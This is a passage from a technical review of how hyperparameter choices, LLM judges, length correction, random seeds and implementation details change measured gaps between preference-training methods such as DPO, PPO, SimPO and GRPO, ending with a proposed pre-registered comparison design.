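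Reported gaps between methods are much smaller on this scale. DPO's 58% win rate against PPO with human judges in Rafailov and colleagues' paper corresponds to 56 points, and PPO's lead over DPO in Xu and colleagues' dialogue test to 42. These figures come from other models and judges, so the comparison is rough. It also compares a full range with the difference between two chosen runs, which exaggerates the contrast because a careful team would avoid the worst settings. If the 16 scores were roughly normally distributed, two settings picked at random would still differ by about 95 points on average (a 63% win rate), which is more than either gap.

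The 295 points also depend on the width of the grid, which went up to a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.08, each twice the highest value in the shared grid. That learning rate gave the best overall result at 1.7 billion parameters, so a team that tuned on the smaller model would have chosen it, though it may look too extreme for a 4-billion-parameter model.

The table lists the best combination at each size, with learning rates in units of 10⁻⁶ and β in brackets.

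| Parameters | Chat benchmarks | Static benchmarks | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8 (0.01) | 4 (0.04) | 4 (0.01) |
| 1.7 billion | 4 (0.02) | 8 (0.01) | 8 (0.01) |
| 4 billion | 0.4 (0.01) | 2 (0.01) | 2 (0.01) |
| 8 billion | 0.4 (0.01) | 4 (0.01) | 1 (0.01) |
| 14 billion | 0.4 (0.01) | 4 (0.02) | 0.4 (0.01) |

For chat, the best learning rate for the larger models was a tenth or less of the best rate for the smaller ones. The best rate for the static benchmarks showed no such drop, and at 8 and 14 billion parameters it was ten times the best rate for chat. Many of the best settings were at the edge of the grid, including a β of 0.01, the lowest tested, so a lower β might have done better.

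### Copying settings from another model

Tuning a large model is expensive, so teams often reuse settings that worked on a smaller one. To test this practice, Mahadik and colleagues ranked the nine shared combinations at each model size and calculated the rank correlation between sizes, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. On the chat benchmarks, the rankings for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models agreed fairly well (0.70), as did those for the three larger models (0.48 to 0.82). Every correlation between the two groups was negative (−0.13 to −0.72), so settings that did well on a small model tended to do badly on a large one.

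These correlations are imprecise. With nine items, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.7 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, and most of the negative ones are weaker than that. The six negative values are also not independent, because they come from only five models, and the models within each group rank the settings similarly.

The performance lost by copying a setting to another model is more useful to know than the correlation. The team measured this loss as normalised regret, which is 0 for the best available setting on the new model and 1 for the worst. Judged on all eleven benchmarks, the combination of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.01 was the best of the nine at both 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Its regret was 0.997 at 4 billion parameters, almost the worst possible, but only 0.287 at 8 billion. This could not have been predicted from the models' sizes. Copying the best setting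 also worked better from 14 billion parameters to 4 billion, where the regret was 0.251, than from 4 billion to 14 billion, where it was 0.784.

Choosing a model of similar size from another family was no more reliable. The rankings agreed for the smallest Qwen3 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama (0.67), but were opposed for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama (−0.67) and for the two 8-billion-parameter models (−0.40). A method comparison that takes its settings from an earlier paper on another model may therefore test one method near its best and another near its worst.

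### Changing the preference data

Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine shared combinations on UltraFeedback, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoints. The table gives the best combination on each dataset and the regret from using it on the other, again over all eleven benchmarks.

| Parameters | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci's best on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback's best on Dolci |
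|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 (0.01) | 4 (0.01) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 (0.01) | 4 (0.04) | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4 billion | 2 (0.01) | 4 (0.04) | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8 billion | 1 (0.01) | 4 (0.04) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 billion | 1 (0.01) | 4 (0.04) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best of the nine settings on each dataset was the worst on the other. A team that tuned DPO on Dolci and then used the same setting to compare it with another method on UltraFeedback would have run DPO with the worst of the nine settings.

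The content of the data may not be the only reason for the difference between UltraFeedback and Dolci. UltraFeedback has 60,000 training pairs, so one pass took about 469 updates, compared with 2,031 on Dolci. A higher learning rate could partly make up for the shorter training. The limits on prompt and answer length also differed. Separating these explanations would have required runs on a subset of Dolci the same size as UltraFeedback.

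The preferred β on UltraFeedback also conflicts with other studies. Here the four larger models did best at 0.04, the highest value in the grid. On the same dataset, Gorbatovski and colleagues and Pan and colleagues got their best results at 0.005 or below. Both groups tuned for AlpacaEval, and Gorbatovski and colleagues used learning rates no higher than 10⁻⁶. The best β probably depends on the learning rate and the benchmark.

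The effect of β also depends on the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results from work on β-DPO, a variant that adjusts β during training. When β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, DPO's win rate fell from 43% to 33% on pairs of similar quality and rose from 7% to 31% on pairs with a large difference. A study that fixed β at 0.1 would have found that DPO did far better on pairs of similar quality than on pairs with a large difference.

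Fan and colleagues ran a similar test of SimPO's margin γ with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. On pairs of similar quality, cutting γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. On pairs with a large difference in quality, the same change lowered it slightly, from 31.5% to 30.2%. They conclude that the effect of γ depends on the data. But they also used a β of 2 for the similar pairs and 10 for the others. The ratio γ/β, which sets the lead SimPO requires, therefore fell from 3 to 0.5 for the similar pairs and from 0.6 to 0.1 for the others. They never tested the pairs with a large difference at a ratio of 3, which gave the 3.2% win rate on similar pairs, so the different results could be due to β.

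SimPO's reputation for robustness may partly reflect the range of ratios tested. In the same figures, on the pairs of similar quality, SimPO still won 46.9% at a ratio of 1.5 but collapsed at 3. The highest ratio in Ahrabian and colleagues' grid was 1.6. The models and data differ, but a somewhat wider grid might have included SimPO runs that failed as badly as some of the DPO runs.

### What to tune on

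Tuning requires a score for comparing settings, and the one that takes the least compute is the loss on held-out preference pairs. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, this loss was a poor predictor of benchmark performance. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the static ones, roughly what a random choice would give if the scores were evenly spread. At 0.6 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat.

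One reason could be that β appears in the DPO loss, so losses at different values of β are not directly comparable. The team therefore also ranked the learning rates separately at each β, but the correlation with the eleven-benchmark score still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. A model's accuracy in ranking its training pairs predicted the score very well for the two smallest models, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00, but poorly for the three larger ones. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models that classify preferences more accurately do not necessarily write better answers.

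The choice of benchmark affects which setting wins. Pairs of chat benchmarks ranked the settings fairly similarly, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.84 depending on model size, but the averages for static benchmarks were only −0.10 to 0.27. Some disagreement is natural because the static benchmarks measure different abilities, but a team that tunes on one of them can't expect its chosen setting to suit the others. Averaging over more benchmarks didn't remove the problem. In random resamples of the eleven benchmarks, the original winner among the nine settings won again only 48 to 71% of the time.

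The chat benchmarks did not always agree either. For Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and the Elo ratings ranked the settings almost identically, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95. AlpacaEval 2 tended to rank them in the opposite order, with correlations of −0.17 to −0.42. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that this could be because the AlpacaEval judge gives a one-token verdict without reasoning, but they did not test this. The disagreement matters because many comparisons of direct methods, including several on Llama models of this size, rely mainly on AlpacaEval 2 for tuning and ranking.

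Changing the judge mattered less. The team scored all the chat answers with two judges, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. When the models being judged had at least 1.7 billion parameters, the two judges' rankings across the combined chat benchmarks correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6 billion parameters the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the answers were too similar in quality to rank reliably. Agreement on single benchmarks was weaker, down to 0.45 for MT-Bench at 14 billion parameters.

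Each setting was trained with only one seed. Agreement between the judges doesn't rule out seed effects, because both assessed the same trained models, and a model that was good because of a lucky seed would have scored well with both. In Li's corrected runs, two seeds of the same DPO recipe at 3 billion parameters differed by 4.1 points on GSM8K. Some of the surprising reversals, such as the setting that was almost the worst at 4 billion parameters but acceptable at 8 billion, could be due to one unlucky run. The broad patterns are more credible because they appear across several neighbouring settings or sizes.

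### Tuning with fewer full runs

A short run on the target model was often a better guide to good settings than a full run on another model. About 30% of the way through training, the ranking of settings had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.90 with the final ranking for the three smaller models, 0.76 at 8 billion parameters and 0.63 at 14 billion. At 4 billion, the top setting at that point was also the best at the end. These correlations may be somewhat inflated, because the early and final scores share a run and a seed.

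Mahadik and colleagues also fitted smooth surfaces to their results and simulated five search methods on them. With time for about 16 full runs, methods that learned from earlier results usually beat random search, but only by 0.01 to 0.16 standard deviations on average. With time for about two full runs, no method did detectably better than random search. Teams with time for so few runs therefore gain little from a sophisticated search method, and their results will probably be closer to an alignment method's typical score than to its best.

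### PPO and rejection sampling

PPO is also sensitive to its settings. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced a reward model designed to ignore features of an answer that don't affect people's preferences, such as length for its own sake. As a baseline, they ran PPO with an ordinary reward model and published the results for all ten settings they tried. Both versions started from Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared their answers. The table shows, for eight of the settings, the percentage of comparisons the baseline won against PPO with the new reward model, counting ties as half a win.

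| Learning rate | KL weight | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | AlpacaFarm prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 | 23.8 | 23.5 | 37.2 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 | 35.3 | 33.5 | 43.9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 35.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 24.6 | 25.5 | 38.8 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | 25.7 | 28.4 | 38.4 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 30.9 | 29.9 | 39.5 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0001 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 40.6 |
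| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | none | 28.8 | 29.5 | 39.2 |

Changing the learning rate alone moved PPO's share by 9 to 12 points, and changing the KL weight alone moved it by 6 to 11. On the helpfulness prompts, the best and worst learning rates were about 97 Elo points apart, again more than the 42- and 56-point gaps between DPO and PPO. This spread isn't comparable to the 295 points for DPO, because Miao and colleagues mostly varied one setting at a time, while the DPO grid varied two together.

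The effect of the KL weight also depends on the learning rate. On the helpfulness prompts, adding a KL weight of 0.001 made no difference at the lowest learning rate but added 6.5 points at the middle rate and 4.0 at the highest. It probably made no difference at the lowest rate because the model hardly moved from the reference model, so there was little to penalise.

In these runs, PPO scored 5 to 10 points lower with a KL weight of 0.05 than with 0.001. Spangher and colleagues tuned 17 methods but tried no KL weight below 0.05. Their stated learning rates jump from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, skipping the value that worked best here, so their search may have missed PPO's best settings. However, the same KL weight can have a different effect in another team's code, because its strength depends on the scale of the reward.

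Most evidence on rejection sampling's sensitivity comes from studies that compared it with other methods. Ahmadian and colleagues found that doubling the number of samples per prompt raised RAFT's win rate by 1.1 to 4.9 points, enough to turn two losses to DPO into wins. Dong and colleagues also found that more samples helped, and *Is it RL or Data?* found that extra rounds helped.

Unlike raising β, raising the number of samples takes more compute. Performance peaks at some value of β, but a team can often keep improving rejection sampling by generating more answers. The best number of samples therefore means little without a limit on compute.

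### New methods and untuned baselines

Papers that introduce new methods still often tune the new method more than its competitors. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) propose a variant of DPO that accounts for how strongly annotators preferred an answer and how uncertain preferences are for each prompt. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, their length-normalised version won 65.3% of comparisons with DPO on 800 prompts, while SimPO won 58.9% against the same DPO model. They say they took the baselines' settings from earlier development or the literature and did not exhaustively retune them. Their main comparison uses a single training seed.

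A 65.3% win rate corresponds to 110 Elo points, a larger lead than most but well below the 295 points that separated DPO settings in Mahadik and colleagues' grid. The size and even the order of the gaps could change if every baseline had its own search. β-DPO, which didn't have one, won under 9% of comparisons with plain DPO, and its answers were more than twice as long. This result more likely reflects settings that didn't suit the model or data than the best β-DPO can do.

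Khorasani and colleagues chose the final version of their method on a panel of 400 prompts, where its win rate was 68.0%. On 800 other prompts, the win rate fell only slightly, to 65.3%, so the choice of prompts explains little of the method's lead. However, this check did not cover the baselines' settings.

Fan and colleagues tested their own method, ξ-DPO, over a much narrower range than they used to criticise SimPO. ξ-DPO has one setting, which they choose as a percentile of the initial differences between preferred and rejected answers. On one dataset, the 90th, 92nd and 95th percentiles gave AlpacaEval win rates between 56.4% and 57.5%. On another, percentiles from 97 to 99.9 gave win rates between 32.4% and 33.2%. Fan and colleagues note that small changes in the percentile can change the margin considerably, but they tested only values close to the ones they recommend. Their SimPO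 test included a margin large enough to ruin training.

In a better-controlled test, Khorasani and colleagues compared their method with a version without the learned uncertainty scale. The full method won 57.7% of the comparisons, a lead of 54 Elo points. About half of its advantage over DPO therefore seems to come from the learned scale. The rest seems to come from the other changes, including length normalisation, and possibly from DPO's settings.

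## Studies of judges, answer length and random seeds

Even with the same training settings, the measured gap between methods can change if a team uses another judge, corrects for answer length or trains with another random seed. These changes are often as large as the reported gaps.

### Longer answers and higher rewards

Preference training tends to make answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of PPO's improvement comes with the extra length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three tasks: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and dialogue (RLCD). They then sorted answers from before and after PPO into 20-token length bands and compared the rewards within each band. If PPO only made answers longer, the overall reward would rise while the reward within each band stayed the same.

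| Task | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 203 and 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

The 2% figure is the least certain, because few WebGPT answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. It was 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter.

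Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models preferred the resulting model to the starting checkpoint in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary PPO scored 58%, 58% and 63%. The annotators' preference for longer answers can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting checkpoint gave even longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers with more description.

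The reward models were a major source of the length bias. On WebGPT, the standard reward model scored the preferred answer higher 61.5% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the training pairs by length reduced accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

Length matters less on some tasks. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. Its PPO models wrote longer summaries than the fine-tuned models they started from, but still outperformed those models when summaries of similar length were compared.

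### Length-controlled win rates

If one method lengthens answers more than another, a judge that favours long answers adds to the gap between the methods' scores. *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 article in the Interconnects newsletter, describes how teams raised their AlpacaEval scores by using preference training to make models chattier, and some small models appeared to match GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 gives a model 805 instructions and compares its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

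Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added a correction. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict on model $m$'s answer to instruction $x$:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big(a_m+\phi_m\tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s}+c_m d_x\Big)$$

Here $a_m$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and $c_m d_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The corrected win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero.

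If a model is exactly as good as the baseline but its answers are one standard deviation longer, and $\phi_m=0.8$ (an invented value), the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The raw win rate is then about 65%, while the corrected one is 50%.

The correction removes most of the effect of answer length, but not all of it. When Dubois and colleagues asked a GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the corrected rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07).

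It can also reorder alignment methods. *SimPO* compared nine of them on an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives win rates in per cent for five of these methods, with their ranks among all nine in brackets. CPO is a direct method without a reference model, and R-DPO adds a length term to the DPO loss. Arena-Hard is a separate test with 500 prompts, and its win rates in this comparison are not corrected for length.

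| Method | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 34.8 (1) | 32.1 (1) | 21.0 (2) |
| CPO | 28.8 (2) | 23.8 (8) | 22.6 (1) |
| DPO | 24.9 (3=) | 26.8 (3) | 16.3 (7) |
| ORPO | 24.9 (3=) | 24.5 (5=) | 20.8 (3) |
| R-DPO | 24.5 (7) | 27.3 (2) | 16.1 (9) |

CPO leads DPO by 3.9 points on AlpacaEval before the length correction and trails it by 3.0 points afterwards. Sampling noise can explain little of this change, because both scores use the same answers to the same prompts. SimPO stays ahead of DPO, but its lead falls from 9.9 points to 5.3.

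A length-corrected score isn't always better, because some of the extra information in a longer answer may be useful and the correction can remove credit for it. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) divides the win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and does not depend on length, and information mass, which does depend on length. The paper also proposes its own adjustment, AdapAlpaca, so a team now has at least three defensible ways to turn answers into a win rate.

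### Agreement between judges and people

Many benchmarks come with a single closed judge model, which its owner can change or retire. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework that runs several of these benchmarks with any judge and records each run's settings. The paper also tests ten combinations of judge and prompt against human votes on the 20 models with the most votes in a public dataset.

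Lushtaku and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.08 to 0.17. If every comparison had a winner and each side won equally often, a kappa of 0.17 would mean agreement on about 58% of comparisons. When the researchers re-annotated 200 comparisons themselves, they reached only about 0.2. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the difficulty of the task and differences in taste. The 20 models were strong and close in quality, and two models trained from the same checkpoint with different alignment methods may be just as hard to tell apart.

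Changing the prompt made little difference to average agreement. Gemini 3.1 Flash had a kappa of 0.17 with the framework's own prompt and 0.16 with Arena-Hard's. A different prompt can still reverse a particular comparison, as it did for DPO and PPO summaries in Rafailov and colleagues' study.

Lushtaku and colleagues also estimated Elo ratings from a judge's verdicts. These ratings differed from those based on human votes by an average of 54 points per model, about as much as DPO and PPO differ in the head-to-head studies. Both open and closed judge models also tend to favour their own writing, which could distort a comparison if one method's training data included answers from the judge's model family.

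A team that can change judges could pick the one that favours its method. The framework therefore has a default judge and saves the full configuration for others to check. Even with the same configuration, a hosted judge may give different results after its owner updates it.

### The effect of judge error on small gaps

Suppose a judge is right with probability $a$ on every prompt and its mistakes are random. If a model gives the better answer on a share $w$ of prompts, its observed win rate is

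$$w_{\text{obs}}=aw+(1-a)(1-w)=\tfrac12+(2a-1)\big(w-\tfrac12\big)$$

With a judge that is 70% accurate, like Spangher and colleagues', a true win rate of 60% would be measured as 0.42 + 0.12 = 54%. The 95% interval is about $\pm0.98/\sqrt n$ for $n$ prompts, or 7 points for 200 prompts, so the measured win rate would be compatible with a draw. Correcting for the judge's errors would give 60% ± 17 points, because the correction magnifies the uncertainty as well as the lead.

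The table shows how many prompts a study needs for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

| True win rate | Observed, judge right 70% of the time | Prompts needed, perfect judge | Prompts needed, judge right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.4% | 19,600 | 122,600 |
| 52% | 50.8% | 4,900 | 30,700 |
| 53% | 51.2% | 2,200 | 13,600 |
| 60% | 54.0% | 200 | 1,200 |

With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the true win rate would have to be about 55% with a perfect judge, and 62% with this one, for the difference to be detected reliably. A lead of 1 to 3 points on a single benchmark of this size is therefore weak evidence, even before allowing for training noise. Many studies instead compare two methods' win rates against a common baseline. Detecting the same difference this way takes about twice as many prompts if the two results are independent, and fewer than that if both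 methods tend to succeed on the same prompts.

Using more prompts reduces only random error. If two methods are equally good but a judge prefers the one with longer answers 55% of the time, a test with 10,000 prompts will show that method winning 55% of comparisons, ± 1 percentage point, and readers would wrongly conclude that it is better.

### Variation between training runs

Adding prompts also doesn't reduce variation from training. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, the gap between two methods with one run each has a standard error of at least 2.8 points, however many prompts the test has.

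Several recent studies that repeated GRPO or a variant of it found less variation than that. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), GRPO's average over six mathematics benchmarks had a standard deviation across three seeds of 0.46 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.44 with a 7-billion-parameter one. *QLPO* (2026) found 0.7 and 0.5 points for GRPO on two models, averaged over five benchmarks. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) found 0.32 points for DAPO, a GRPO variant, over 14 benchmarks. In *WinDOM* (2026), three GRPO runs from the same checkpoint scored within 0.9 points of each other on all three tests, although the seed also determined which 8,000 prompts they trained on.

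These figures may understate the variation in other settings. Averaging over many benchmarks smooths out swings on any one of them, and three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate.

Three runs of one supervised fine-tuning recipe in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The middle run did much worse on logic questions, and 41% of its answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. This looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ, the paper gives the number of seeds per recipe as

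$$n\approx2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. With σ = 4.4, detecting a 3.2-point difference takes about 40 seeds per recipe. With σ = 0.5, about six are enough for a 1-point difference.

Running both methods with the same seeds and comparing them within each seed sometimes reduces the noise. A new method in *The Illusion of Diversity* beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with the smaller model. The standard deviation of these gains is 0.17, compared with about 0.76 for independent runs with the same spread. But the gains over DAPO in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* were 3.2, 3.7 and 2.5 points, which vary slightly more than gains from independent runs would. A shared seed can match the order of the data, but two models that sample their own answers soon train on different answers.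 Pairing may be more reliable for offline methods. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), the gain from DPO over supervised fine-tuning was much larger than its variation across five seeds.

Some methods may also be more sensitive to the seed than others. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five training sequences on three models with three seeds each. Adding DPO generally made political agreement scores less sensitive to the seed, but its effect on later GRPO training varied by model and measure. The same number of seeds may therefore give a more precise result for one method than for another.

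Seeds also affect answer length. In *QLPO*, the standard deviation of GRPO's answer length across seeds was about 12% of the mean. With a judge that favours long answers, this would make win rates vary more, which an accuracy test wouldn't show. The paper's new method was only 0.3 and 0.4 points more accurate than GRPO, less than the variation between seeds, but its answers were 27% and 49% shorter. The data therefore support the claim that the method shortens answers, but not that it improves accuracy.

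### Seeds in the reward model

The reward model's seed adds another source of variation to RLHF and rejection sampling. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, the 25 models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

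The reward models disagreed much more when choosing the best of 64 new summaries. Two with the same pretraining seed picked the same summary 43% of the time, and two with different pretraining seeds did so 26% of the time (chance would be under 2%). Rejection sampling trains on these choices, so two teams with equally accurate reward models could train on mostly different answers. Disagreement between reward models also grew during RLHF, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

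Averaging several reward models improved the selection of summaries in best-of-64 sampling. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons with the starting model. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an average of five reward models that shared a pretraining seed, and to 90.0% with five that had different pretraining seeds. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, which may have inflated all three win rates. The 4.7-point gain over a single reward model is still larger than many reported gaps between methods.

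Averaging can't remove errors that all the reward models share. After RLHF on summaries, the outputs were about twice as long even with the averaged reward. In dialogue, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50% with three of the five reward models and with their average, compared with about 8% in the preference data. A study that repeats PPO with several seeds but a single reward model can't show how results vary between reward models.

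Huang and colleagues trained the supervised model, the reward model and the PPO model with four seeds at each of three model sizes, using a single learning rate throughout. The best model with 6.9 billion parameters won nearly 80% of comparisons with human-written summaries. At 1 billion parameters, two of the four PPO runs won less than 20%, even though they reached higher training rewards than the other two. These two models had drifted far from the reference model and produced text with the words run together. A team that ran only one seed at that size would have had an even chance of concluding that PPO fails on this task.

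The reward models may have contributed to those failures. At 1 billion parameters, they agreed with GPT-3.5, the judge, on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 77% at 6.9 billion. The spread of reward scores also varied across seeds, by about 15% at 2.8 billion parameters, so the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward differed between runs with the same β.

Across all the seeds and sizes, DPO's implicit reward ranked held-out pairs less accurately than the explicit reward model, although both trained on the same pairs in the same order.

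### Differences in code

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details, several of which affect length. Many programs use the same token to mark the end of an answer and to fill empty space in a batch. Training then ignores the end marker, so the model may never learn to stop. Another detail is a fixed reward of −1 for any answer that doesn't end within the length limit, which encourages brevity.

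Reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch, lowered PPO's win rate and shortened its summaries. At equal lengths, models with and without whitening did about equally well. A team that compared raw win rates would have attributed the difference to the algorithm, though it comes mostly from length.

There is less evidence on whole training libraries. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) built AlignTune, a toolkit that can run the same configuration with TRL, a widely used library, or Unsloth, which is faster and uses less memory. In their own tests, the two libraries gave similar final scores for DPO on one model and GRPO on another. The researchers also warn that loading Unsloth modifies shared code, so two runs with identical settings can train differently if they load their libraries in a different order. Two tests can't establish that libraries are interchangeable, particularly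 for PPO, where different teams' code has given opposite results on the same dataset.

### Separating noise from choices

Repeating an experiment reduces noise but doesn't show which analysis choice is right. The gap between CPO and DPO changes sign with the length correction, and extra seeds wouldn't make the corrected and uncorrected scores agree, because they measure different things. The table therefore separates variation that repetition can reduce from variation that comes from analysis choices.

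| Source of variation | Noise or choice | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the test | Noise | Add prompts |
| Random judge mistakes | Noise | Add prompts or repeat judgements |
| Training seed | Noise | Train more runs |
| Reward-model seed | Noise | Train several reward models |
| Which judge, with which instructions | Choice | Report the gap under each |
| Raw or length-controlled score | Choice | Report both |
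| Library and implementation details | Choice | Rerun with the alternatives |

Treating a choice as noise hides information. Averaging CPO's 3.9-point lead with its 3.0-point deficit gives a lead of about half a point, which suggests that the methods are nearly equal, when the result depends on how much the user values length. Noise can also be mistaken for the effect of a choice. A specification curve with one run per setting may seem to show that a learning rate favours one method when that method only had a lucky seed.

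Evaluation choices take the least compute to vary because they don't require new training. A team can save each model's answers once and score them again with other judges and instructions. Three judges, two sets of instructions, and raw or length-corrected scores give 12 evaluation specifications for every pair of trained models. Six need no new judgements, because correcting for length only requires fitting a regression to existing verdicts.

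Lushtaku and colleagues list prices from $0.25 to $4.16 per 1,000 judgements. Judging all 70 models from Mahadik and colleagues' main DPO sweep on AlpacaEval's prompts, with the answers in both orders, would take 112,700 judgements and cost between $28 and $470 per judge, far less than training the models. Changing the sampling temperature or the limit on answer length would require new answers but no new training.

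## A design for varying the choices together

Rescoring saved answers shows how the judge and the length correction affect the gap between two methods. Varying the other choices requires more training, but two published tables already contain enough matched results for very small specification curves. Neither team drew one, so the gaps below come from subtracting one of their reported results from another.

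### Two curves from published numbers

Li's main result for online reinforcement learning is that SGRPO, a version of GRPO, outscores DPO by 8.9 points. The paper includes three other comparisons of the two methods.

| SGRPO's lead over DPO | Model size | Test |
|---|---|---|
| +8.9 | 1.5 billion | GSM8K |
| +0.2 | 1.5 billion | Average of three general reasoning tests |
| +0.1 | 1.5 billion | MATH |
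| −1.5 | 0.5 billion | GSM8K |

The median lead is about 0.2 points, but it depends on how an analyst counts the results. Listing the three general tests separately gives leads of 0.87, 0 and −0.15, and the median of the six results falls to 0.04. Adding GSPO, another version of GRPO, to the original four results adds leads of −14.1 and −9.5 and lowers the median to −0.7.

SGRPO had a large lead on the task it trained for at one model size, and nothing in the paper shows the lead extending further. This curve doesn't show that the 8.9-point gap is an illusion, though, because training hardly changed scores on the general tests, and such tests will show a gap near zero between any two methods.

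In Ivison and colleagues' results, PPO outscores DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 points on HH-RLHF, 0.3 on Nectar, 0.6 on StackExchange, and 1.2 on both UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena. The median lead is 0.6. But each figure is an average over six skills. Across the 30 combinations of dataset and skill, PPO leads in 15, DPO leads in 14, and one is tied, with a median PPO lead of 0.2. PPO's median lead on coding is 1.8 points, but it trails DPO by a median of 2.0 points on truthfulness.

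Neither curve is a true multiverse analysis. Three of Li's four results come from one training recipe at one model size. Ivison and colleagues' five results all start from the same checkpoint and use one learning rate and one β per method. Such curves can't show whether a gap between methods depends on the settings, which is the main thing a team would want to learn from them.

### Rules to write before training

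The design in the rest of this section is a proposal that no team has run. It combines existing techniques with precautions against the problems in earlier comparisons, and other teams could reasonably choose different numbers.

The design compares four training recipes: offline DPO, online DPO, GRPO and repeated rejection sampling. Including both kinds of DPO separates the effect of fresh answers from the effect of the loss.

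The team first needs a rule for which options are defensible. Requiring a precedent, such as a published recipe or a library default, is a good start but leaves too many options. Ivison and colleagues compared their PPO code with four other implementations on eight details, such as whether the critic starts from the reward model's weights. Only one detail, advantage normalisation, was common to all five. Switching each of the other seven on or off would give 2⁷ = 128 versions of PPO. A team should vary the few details most likely to change the gap and state which value it uses for the rest.

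The team can choose each method's range of settings using pilot runs on a dataset outside the main analysis. If a method's best setting is at the edge of its range, the team extends every method's range by one step. The pilot can also identify tests on which no method changes the score, and settings so weak that training barely changes the model. The team should drop both before it sees which method performs best.

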